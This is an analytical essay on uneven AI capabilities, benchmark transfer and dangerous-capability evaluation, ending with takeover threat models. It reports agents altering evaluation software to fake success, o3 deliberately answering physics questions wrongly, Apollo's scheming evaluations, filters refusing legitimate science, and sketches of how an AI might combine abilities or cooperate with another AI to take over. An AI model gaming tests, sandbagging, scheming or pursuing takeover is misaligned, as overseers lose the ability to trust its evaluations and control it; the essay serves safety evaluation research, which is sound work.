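In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms, and the chatbots often failed to ask about them. When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the person did not always include it in their final answer. Two people who described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain got opposite advice, and one was told to lie down in a dark room. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted how people would do.

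Exam writers have already done much of a doctor's work by selecting the relevant facts and stating them clearly. The problem here differs from case specificity, which troubled medical examiners because knowledge of one disease did little to predict knowledge of another. The chatbot had the knowledge needed for the case in question, but the person using it still did not benefit.

Participants in the Oxford study were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take more care over the answer. The three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the measured size of the gap is out of date. The reason for the gap may still apply, because any system that advises people depends on what they tell it and what they do with the reply.

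Trained users and a well-designed system can change the result. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that checked clinicians' decisions during nearly 40,000 patient visits. It used GPT-4o, which was also one of the Oxford chatbots. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Both organisations had an interest in a good result, but the contrast suggests that a model's usefulness can depend as much on how people work with it as on its knowledge.

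### Training, missing context and harsher marking

Reinforcement learning is easy to use where a program can check the answer, so models get more practice at checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. This fits the training experiments in which practice with checked answers improved open-ended conversation much less than practice with a reward model did.

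InnovationEval complicates this explanation, because a program could score the final result there too. But the models lacked quick, reliable feedback along the way. Each idea took an expensive training run to test, and chance could make a bad idea look good. The enzyme project has the same problem, so for the reviewer the speed and cost of feedback may matter more than whether the project has a measurable result.

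Benchmarks also leave out context. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the instructions alone, and it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project would need less time. Most jobs also require knowing what colleagues agreed last month and which of the manager's instructions to take literally.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons therefore greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

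The gap is probably real, but those ratios are unreliable. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates based on general index scores, not METR's direct measurements. If the companies base task lengths on how long their own experienced staff would take, they will also count the same work as shorter than METR would, because METR bases its lengths on newcomers' times.

The result of Epoch AI's graphics task suggests that missing context is not the main problem. Fable 5.1 was given many examples and still missed what made them good. Some context may be hard to write down, but the model had much of what a new designer would have had.

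Open-ended work is also marked to a different standard. METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking part of it. In one 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of 18 real software tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It often lacked documentation or proper tests of its own. Because the same code was judged both ways, this part of the gap comes from the marking.

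Epoch AI's checklist is strict in the same way. If a model has a 65 percent chance of meeting each of a task's ten items, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per item, that rises to about 60 percent. Real items are not independent, but the example shows how a model can seem to fail everything for a long time and then pass many tasks within a few months.

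A 50 percent horizon is a lenient standard by comparison. If *β* is still about 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about five and a half hours and a 99 percent horizon of eight minutes. The 99 percent figure is only an illustration, because it extrapolates the curve far beyond anything METR can measure. But an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time should expect that from the model only on tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

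Harsher marking cannot explain every failure. Astra's misreading of its own faulty experiment and the lucky reruns in InnovationEval were errors by any standard. Both were failures to judge evidence well, and they seem to fit better with the first explanation, that models have had too little practice at work where nobody supplies the right answer.

### Progress on work that is hard to score

Models are improving at open-ended work too. Kinniment and colleagues found gains on METR's hard-to-score tasks as well as its checkable ones. In Epoch AI's results, models went from failing all of Ho's tasks to meeting two thirds of a strict checklist.

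The best result so far comes from a test of research taste, or skill at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separated this skill from programming by having the tested model design experiments and interpret the results, while the same second model wrote the code in every case. The test used eight new problems of the kind that AI laboratories work on, each with a limit of 40 hours on an advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each became the standard.

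Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. Sherburn estimates that it needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same result, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. On this measure, the best models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, performance doubles only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both figures can be right if scores rise slowly with extra computing, because matching a slightly better score then takes much more computing.

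TasteVal and InnovationEval, whose results seem to contradict each other, set different tasks and tested different models. TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem with a score to improve and a colleague to write the code, and the model has to beat experts who had a limited budget. InnovationEval requires the model to develop, on its own, a new method that works as well as a successful published one. Neither tests the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the hardest part of research to score.

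Scores on checkable tasks seem to give some idea of which models will be better at open-ended work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's workplace test in October, and they had the two highest scores on its general index when Astra came out. But both fell short on every workplace task, which their index scores did not indicate. The reviewer could sensibly use a programming score to choose which model to try first on the enzyme project, but she would need a biologist to read the model's plans.

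## Can a dangerous-capability evaluation in one domain predict competence in another?

Suppose the safety reviewer gives the programming model a dangerous-capability evaluation in cybersecurity. The result alone doesn't show whether the model is dangerous in biology. If the model fails, she needs evidence that it also couldn't help anyone cause serious harm with biology before her company can skip a second evaluation. If it passes, she needs a different kind of evidence to conclude that it is dangerous in biology too.

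### What a pass or a failure establishes

Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, so developers' safeguards must protect against every ability it has already shown. However, a pass shows the tested ability only if it is genuine. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges on blogs, or altered the evaluation software so that it reported success. Such an agent has shown an ability that might well worry a reviewer, but not the one the evaluation was meant to test.

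A reviewer who concludes that a model can't do a dangerous task because it failed a proxy task must assume that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. That assumption is reasonable if the proxy is an unavoidable step in the dangerous task. It is much less reasonable if the two tasks belong to different domains. Most biologists are bad at breaking into computers, and a model could likewise be good at biology but bad at hacking.

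Models also fail tasks they can do. In one cybersecurity test that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of a certain kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent over several attempts. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors in using tools can account for more than half of an agent's failures. They also found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in a test of airline customer service had caused it to understate by nearly 50 percent how often agents succeed five times in a row. A model may even fail on purpose. In one record, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get some physics questions wrong because a high score would count against it.

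Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. For misuse, they accept a weaker standard, where evaluators only have to be better than potential attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. That standard does not work for an AI acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

AI companies nevertheless rely on models' test failures in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Many frameworks use precursor evaluations, which test for a simpler ability that the company expects to appear before the dangerous one. If a model fails the precursor evaluation, the company assumes it can safely continue training the model until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart found this idea of a "safety buffer" stated explicitly in the first versions of Anthropic's and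 Google DeepMind's frameworks, and implied in OpenAI's.

The buffer fails if the gap between the two abilities is so small that a model can cross it before the next test. It also fails if the abilities appear together, which could happen if a single improvement in training produced both. The assumption that the precursor appears first is even harder to defend in what Burnham called the "contingent" world, where models have many separate abilities that developers must improve one by one. The order in which abilities appear would then depend partly on what developers choose to train. A company that bought a large collection of biology problems could produce a model that had the dangerous ability but still failed a precursor test in another domain.

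Barnett and Thiergart are right that a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test can't prove the model safe. The failure may still be evidence against danger, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the tested ability predicts the untested one.

### Apollo's early warnings

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has checked whether its precursor evaluations predicted scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Apollo built the precursor evaluations in May 2024 to test whether models could reason about themselves and about what other people know. In one task, a model had to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without revealing the baby's sex to the user beforehand. In December 2024 Apollo published evaluations of scheming itself.

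In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research ran both sets of evaluations on 22 models. Each evaluation had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints they gave, and every model attempted each one 100 times.

Precursor scores predicted scheming scores poorly. The precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with an index of the models' general capability, but the scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.412, just short of statistical significance for 22 models. If general capability were all that the two sets of scores shared, the correlation between them would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, by Spearman's formula. Precursor scores would then account for about 11 percent of the variation in scheming scores.

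Precursor tests can be a useful alarm without predicting exact scheming scores. A company might only need to know, for example, that no model averaging below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs rarely missed a scheming model, but often only because the scheming threshold was very high, at 0.85 in one case.

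The hard versions of the precursor tasks were the worst predictors. A precursor should be easier than the capability it warns of, but the hard versions usually depended on a single unexpected insight, and even very capable models often scored zero on them. The easy versions predicted somewhat better, which suggests that bad design explains part of the result and that a more carefully designed set of precursors might do better.

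The study is also an imperfect test of whether ability transfers, because a scheming score depends on willingness as well as ability. A model that could scheme but doesn't will score zero, which weakens the correlation even if the underlying abilities are related. Whatever the cause, a weak correlation makes the precursors less useful to a company relying on them for a warning. Apollo considers the precursors clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible.

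Ability also only partly predicts behaviour within a single domain. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models separately on how much hazardous chemistry and biology they knew, how well they resisted attempts at misuse, and how usable their answers were when they did comply. The rank correlations between the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Those figures are imprecise with so few models, but a knowledge score clearly can't replace the other two.

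A more direct check would be to see whether the same models rank highest in developers' published results for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, but those results are a poor basis for comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that companies use different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, so an apparent difference between two models may only reflect their different tests.

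### From biology questions to laboratory work

Biology offers better evidence, because researchers have measured both how well models answer questions and how much they help people in a laboratory. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Until about then, according to METR (2026), companies could help rule out serious risk by showing that models scored below experts on biology tests. Once models beat the experts, companies could no longer make that argument, and nobody knew how much danger the high scores implied.

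The concern is uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured it on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and spent up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an uncertainty range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

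The results in a real laboratory were much less impressive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to complete a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. The table shows how many succeeded, along with forecasts by biology experts and by people with a record of accurate forecasting.

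| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to combine the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, so AI probably helped somewhat.

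That entire range lies just below the range for the computer-based problems. The comparison is loose because answering a question correctly differs from completing a practical task, but both studies used models of the same generation. A reviewer who had seen only the scores on the computer-based problems would have expected much more uplift in the laboratory.

Participants' lack of hands-on laboratory skill may explain part of the result, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models also gave bad advice. One task began with planning that people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as getting past an early planning step and only 12 as completing the task, which implied a success rate of 21 percent. The participants'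 notebooks showed that no more than 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Among those people, the success rate may have been as high as 41 percent.

The models therefore failed partly at the kind of work that biology tests are supposed to measure. The users also contributed to the problem, as in the Oxford study of medical chatbots, because novices wrote less precise prompts than experts would and were poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poor prompts better, so a new trial could well find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence of how much current models can help a novice.

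The same problem remains if a model runs the experiments instead of a novice, as might happen at the reviewer's company. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in which agents operated an atomic-force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a tiny probe. The agents' ability to answer questions about the field did not reliably predict their competence in the laboratory. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has newer models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, with results drawn mostly from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. In the enzyme project, that error could lead to weeks of work on the wrong remedy for a culture that failed to grow.

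### How much does an average score rule out?

A correlation shows how much a result in one domain should change the reviewer's opinion about another. Suppose that a model's scores in two domains, *x* and *y*, are in standard deviations above the average model, and that they correlate at *r*. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, then among models with a given *x*, the average *y* is *rx* and the standard deviation of *y* is √(1 − *r*²). The chance that a model is more than one standard deviation above average in the untested domain is therefore

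chance = 1 − Φ((1 − *rx*) / √(1 − *r*²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point.

If *r* is 0.68, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories, a model with an average score in the tested domain (*x* = 0) has about a 9 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, which is 1/0.733, or 1.36, standard deviations above its expected score. For a model half a standard deviation above average, the expected *y* is 0.34, the threshold is 0.90 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 18 percent. The table gives the chance for other scores and correlations. The column for 0.42 is a rough guide to models closer together in general ability.

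| Score in the tested domain | *r* = 0.42 | *r* = 0.68 | *r* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 6% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| Average | 14% | 9% | 1% |
| Half a standard deviation above | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| One standard deviation above | 26% | 33% | 41% |

If biology scores follow a bell curve, a model chosen without any test has a 16 percent chance of scoring more than one standard deviation above average. Knowing that its cybersecurity score is average lowers that chance only to 9 percent. If a regulator excused 100 models from a biology evaluation because their cybersecurity scores were average, about nine would be above that threshold. Among similar models, where the correlation is 0.42, the regulator would learn almost nothing from the cybersecurity score.

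High scores in one domain are also weak evidence of competence in another. A model one standard deviation above average in cybersecurity has a one in three chance of being equally far above average in biology. The reviewer should treat a pass in one domain as a good reason to test the other.

The calculation treats a rank correlation as a Pearson correlation, which makes little difference here. A more important assumption is that the new model resembles those used to measure the correlation. Training a model heavily on biology would break that assumption. The 0.68 figure also comes from ordinary benchmarks, and dangerous abilities may be more or less closely related to one another.

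The reviewer also needs to know what level of ability is dangerous. The example sets it at one standard deviation above average, but whether a model can help someone make a toxin does not depend on how good other models are. As models improve, the average rises past any fixed level of ability. An average score today may represent more skill than the best model had two years ago, so it is little reassurance that a model is safe.

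### Checking a proxy before relying on it

One remedy is to show that a proxy task predicts performance on other tasks before using it to judge performance on a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks on a common set of dimensions and calculating how similar any two of them are. Researchers would set a range of similarity in advance, then check whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on harmless tasks within that range. Setting the range first would avoid a problem with Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of transfer, which is that people often judge the distance between tasks after seeing the result.

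Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of a passing standard, that the proxy should explain more than 25 percent of the variation in new data. This is a modest requirement, equivalent to a correlation above 0.5. In the calculation above, a model with an average score on a proxy that just met this standard would still have a 12 percent chance of being above the line, compared with 16 percent for an untested model. Evaluators could use the standard to identify useless proxies, but a company would need a much better proxy before it skipped a test of the dangerous ability.

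Validation also requires many people to attempt many tasks, with and without AI, which takes months. The last step, from the harmless tasks to the harmful one, is still an extrapolation because nobody can ethically run the harmful task.

Vaccaro and colleagues would reduce the cost by using earlier trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

uplift = *β*₁ × benchmark 1 + *β*₂ × benchmark 2 + … + *βₙ* × benchmark *n*

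Each *β* measures how much uplift changes when that benchmark score rises by a point. A developer could estimate a new model's uplift within hours and save human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. But each human trial provides only a few data points, one for each model tested, and very few large trials have been run. Estimating even three or four weights with any confidence would require many more trials.

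### Cheap substitutes for agent tests

Prediction is much easier when researchers already have scores for many models on the target task. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used short questions to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, three of which involve repairing or testing software. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of those three, SWE-bench Verified, costs an estimated $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. Short questions usually cost a cent or two each.

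PACE starts with 14 models' scores on the agent benchmarks and on 19 ordinary ones. For each agent benchmark, it selects 100 questions from the ordinary benchmarks on which the models' results best track their agent scores, and fits a weighted sum of those results to the agent scores. Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time, choosing the questions and weights from the other 13, and predicting the missing model's score.

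The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points and cost less than 1 percent as much as the full tests. They put pairs of models in the right order 84 percent of the time. The average error was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, at 2.1 points, but the method also ranked models least accurately there. The models' scores on that benchmark were presumably close together, which makes it easy to predict each score closely but hard to rank the models correctly.

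Many of the questions that PACE selected for SWE-bench Verified involve pictures, even though the benchmark consists of software repairs that models carry out entirely in text. According to Song and colleagues, most of the 14 models could already handle the coding questions, so those did little to distinguish them. The picture questions helped because, among these models, those that did better on them also tended to be better at repairing software.

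A prediction of this kind can be accurate even if the two tasks share none of Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements, but only if the pattern continues. If a developer improved a model's vision and nothing else, PACE could predict an improvement in software repair that had not happened. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model is designed or trained differently. Judges that had learned from earlier models made a similar error with the first reasoning models, badly underestimating their mathematical ability.

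A developer could use this approach to monitor a dangerous ability cheaply while a model is still in training. It would first have to run the full dangerous-capability evaluation on a dozen or more models, then repeat it occasionally on new ones to check that the proxy still worked. The proxy would also carry over any flaw in the evaluation, since it can at best predict the evaluation score.

### Testing the ability itself

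Testing the ability of interest directly, as Apollo recommends, avoids most of these problems but can be slow and expensive. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers released four leading models during the trial. Benchmarks aren't necessarily cheaper to create, but a developer can rerun them on every new model. METR estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

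The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the Active Site trial's result and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. The Active Site trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but its upper estimate of 2.62 makes a fivefold benefit unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025.

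METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. If a trial then found more uplift than expected, developers could tighten the safeguards on models they had already released. The plan doesn't work for open models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It also depends on how dangerous a model could become in the six months between trials.

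Some direct tests can be much shorter. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This design suits AI research, where an experiment can finish within a day, but an eight-week biology trial cannot fit into eight hours when the cells need weeks to grow.

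A direct test can still underestimate the danger. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and more practised users might have got better results from the same models. The trial also tested only novices, and a poor result for novices with AI is weak evidence about what experts could do with it. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new. For the most harmful tasks, nobody can run a direct test.

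### The price of a safety margin

A company that can't test a dangerous ability directly can leave a margin for error by taking precautions while a model's score on a proxy test is still well below the level that seems worrying. The less reliably the proxy predicts the dangerous ability, the wider the margin must be.

Suppose the reviewer will excuse a model from the biology evaluation only if it has at most a 1 percent chance of being above the line in biology. If cybersecurity and biology scores have a correlation of 0.68, she can excuse only models that score at least 1.04 standard deviations below average in cybersecurity. About 15 percent of models score that low, so the other 85 percent would need the biology evaluation, although only 16 percent of all models are above the line. With a correlation of 0.42, the cutoff falls to 2.6 standard deviations below average, and only four models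 in a thousand would be excused. With a correlation of 0.9, an average cybersecurity score would be enough, and half of all models would be excused.

A cybersecurity score is of little use for deciding which models can skip a biology evaluation, because a cutoff with a safe margin would exempt so few of them. Margins are more practical within a domain, where a well-chosen proxy may predict the dangerous ability closely. Even there, a margin protects only against ordinary prediction errors. It does not help if a model fails the proxy on purpose, or if a new kind of training gives it the dangerous ability before the ability the proxy measures.

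Safeguards also take time to build. METR notes in its post that the filters AI companies use to block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and it recommends that companies start before a trial shows that they are needed. Companies that start early may build safeguards they don't need, and filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions. They might block work like the reviewer's enzyme project, for example.

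## What happens to threat models if capability is uneven?

Uneven capability, meaning that an AI is strong in some fields and weak in others, affects two kinds of threat model differently. Some threat models describe harms that depend mainly on one field, such as biology, and safety margins work best for these. Others describe an AI that is good at many things at once.

### How many abilities a threat requires

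In the narrowest threat models, a person misuses an AI that is strong in one field. Someone who wants to make a toxin may already have the money and somewhere to work, and lack only the knowledge. The AI could supply that knowledge even if it were very bad at persuasion or computer security.

An AI would need several skills to automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An AI that did all of this well might pose a biological threat even if it knew no biology at the start, because it might build a successor that did.

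The broadest threat models describe a takeover, in which an AI gains lasting control against people's wishes. Such an AI would have to plan over a long period, persuade or deceive people, develop technology and get past computer security without anyone stopping it. A serious weakness in any of these abilities could expose the plan.

| Threat | What the AI must do well | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
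| Misuse in one field | One kind of technical work, and explaining it | Motive, money and physical work |
| Automated AI research | Most stages of AI research | Computers, data and permission |
| Takeover | Planning, persuasion, science and security together | Little or no knowing help |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses a similar set of threats: chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model doing important work pursues goals its developer did not intend. This last threat can require fewer abilities than a takeover from outside, because a model that already writes a company's code does not have to break into its computers.

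Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field, if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. They also consider harm from careless organisations and from companies racing one another, which may depend more on what those organisations and companies decide than on what the AI can do. How broad an AI's abilities must be to pose a threat therefore depends partly on how much control people have already given it.

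### Why abilities might arrive together

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for an all-round threat in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field that matters. He listed six abilities that would make an AI powerful: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. He argued that an AI that began with only the first could use it to acquire the other five.

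*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view common among people who work on AI safety, that AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years and that this will quickly lead to systems far better than the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task. The step from the first claim to the second assumes that skill at AI research can produce skill at everything else.

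Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how general an AI's abilities could be in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are larger than chimpanzees' but similar in design, and that evolution had only a few million years to produce the difference. Yet people can farm, do physics and travel to the moon, none of which their ancestors evolved to do. A modest improvement in general machinery apparently made people more capable in every field, and he thought an AI that improved its own machinery could advance in the same way, perhaps very fast.

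Hanson thought people pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they could share and accumulate what they learned. He thought an AI would likewise be powerful because it had a large stock of knowledge and specialised tools, which many organisations would build, copy and sell to one another. He therefore considered it unlikely that a single project would leap ahead of the rest of the world in every field.

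Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without records of human games and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that simple, general methods could overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one game is little evidence that a simple system could master a wide range of tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include Yudkowsky, uses the same example to argue that systems with human-level generality would soon become superintelligent. AlphaGo Zero shows that progress need not stop at the human level. It is much weaker evidence about generality, because a Go program can easily play unlimited practice games, and the winner of each is always clear.

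In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two ways of building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system for each job. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills and applies them to new tasks with little or no further training. Ngo expected task-based training to work for tasks that offer plenty of practice. He doubted that it could produce a good chief executive, because a chief executive's decisions depend on a huge range of information and take years to play out. He thought an AI that could do that job would probably have learned its skills on other tasks.

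Today's language models combine the two approaches. Training on text about most subjects lets a model attempt tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, but developers also train models heavily on particular kinds of work, especially programming and mathematics. In the training experiments, this focused training sometimes improved performance in other domains and sometimes harmed it.

In 2022 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected some AI eventually to generalise so far beyond its training that it would master one science after another in a short time. He argued that sound reasoning works in every field and that failed predictions expose bad reasoning, but that nothing comparable corrects a system's goals. He therefore feared that an AI's abilities would carry over to new fields while its safety training would not, and called this the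 "sharp left turn".

Broad measures of progress, such as Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, have risen fast but without a single leap across unrelated fields. However, a steady average can hide jumps in individual abilities, and past steadiness does not rule out a later leap. One limitation listed in Anthropic's August report is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

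### Why abilities might stay apart

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler agreed that AI could automate AI research and exceed people in every field, but disagreed that one agent with its own goals would have all these abilities. He expected a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new services, so the research process as a whole could improve itself even if no individual program did, while people chose what to build.

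An AI takeover requires one system that can draw on all the necessary abilities and uses them for its own ends. Under Drexler's arrangement, the world might contain AI services with superhuman skill in strategy, chemistry and hacking, but none of them would be pursuing a plan that needed the others. People could still combine the services for a harmful purpose, so his arrangement reduces the risk of misuse much less than the risk of takeover.

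Companies sell the same AI model to lawyers, biologists and programmers, and let it act for hours with a wide choice of tools, which differs somewhat from what Drexler expected. One system can therefore combine abilities more easily, even if each ability took separate training.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting on their own. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. They note that most evaluations of AI's progress towards automating AI research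 use checkable tasks.

Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, open-ended assignments instead. In its first results, agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so the result would be more informative if they had judged human papers alongside the agents' papers. But it is consistent with other evidence of weak judgment, such as Newsroom America's account that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

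Kapoor and colleagues still take automated AI research seriously and plan to repeat the test with newer models. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how much one can infer about other work from progress on checkable work.

### What unevenness does to the odds

Suppose a takeover plan requires five abilities, and a future model has a 0.8 probability of having each one. If the abilities are independent, the probability that it has all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If they always occur together, the probability is 0.8.

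Now suppose there are five separate threats, each needing only one ability, such as designing toxins or attacking power grids. The model has a 0.2 probability of having each ability. If the abilities are independent, the probability that it has at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If they always occur together, the probability is 0.2.

In the second example, models have an average of one dangerous ability (5 × 0.2 = 1), whether the abilities occur together or independently. If they occur together, four in five models have none and the rest have all five. If they are independent, two thirds of models have at least one, but only about one in 3,000 has all five.

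Real abilities presumably fall in between. The table uses the same bell-curve assumption and the same correlations, 0.42 and 0.68, as the calculation for cybersecurity and biology scores. The two probabilities in each row add up to 1 only because 0.8 and 0.2 do.

| Correlation between abilities | Has all five, at 0.8 each | Has at least one of five, at 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
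| 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If each ability is as likely as before, uneven capability makes it less likely that a system is dangerous across many fields and more likely that it is unexpectedly dangerous in one. This should reassure people who worry mainly about takeover, but not those who worry mainly about misuse. A safety reviewer would have to test every dangerous field, because a mediocre overall score could hide one ability that matters. Kapoor and colleagues want more effort put into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. That makes particular sense if dangerous abilities are likely to appear in fields nobody was testing.

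Uneven capability may make takeover less likely only for a while, because models keep improving. Suppose takeover requires five independent abilities. If a model has a 0.5 probability of having each one, the probability that it has all five is 0.03. This rises to 0.33 if each probability is 0.8, and to 0.77 if each is 0.95. The threat could therefore seem remote for a long time and then become likely within a few generations of models, as the last weak abilities catch up. To an outsider this might look like Soares's sharp left turn, even though no single ability had jumped.

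Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together as if one formula covered every route to catastrophe. The warning applies to this example too. Abilities come in degrees, and a plan can often succeed despite a weakness in one of them. An AI may also have more than one plan available. If it had two, each requiring three different abilities, again at 0.8 each, the probability that it could carry out a given plan would be 0.51, and the probability that it could carry out at least one would be 0.76. A system with an obvious weakness would have reason to choose the plan that avoided it.

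### Borrowing a missing ability

An AI that lacks an ability might get it from another AI. Suppose two models cooperate, and each has a 0.8 probability of having each of the five abilities, with independent gaps. The probability that at least one of them has a given ability is 0.96, so the probability that they cover all five is 0.96⁵, or about 0.82. This is slightly higher than the 0.8 probability for a single model that has either all five abilities or none.

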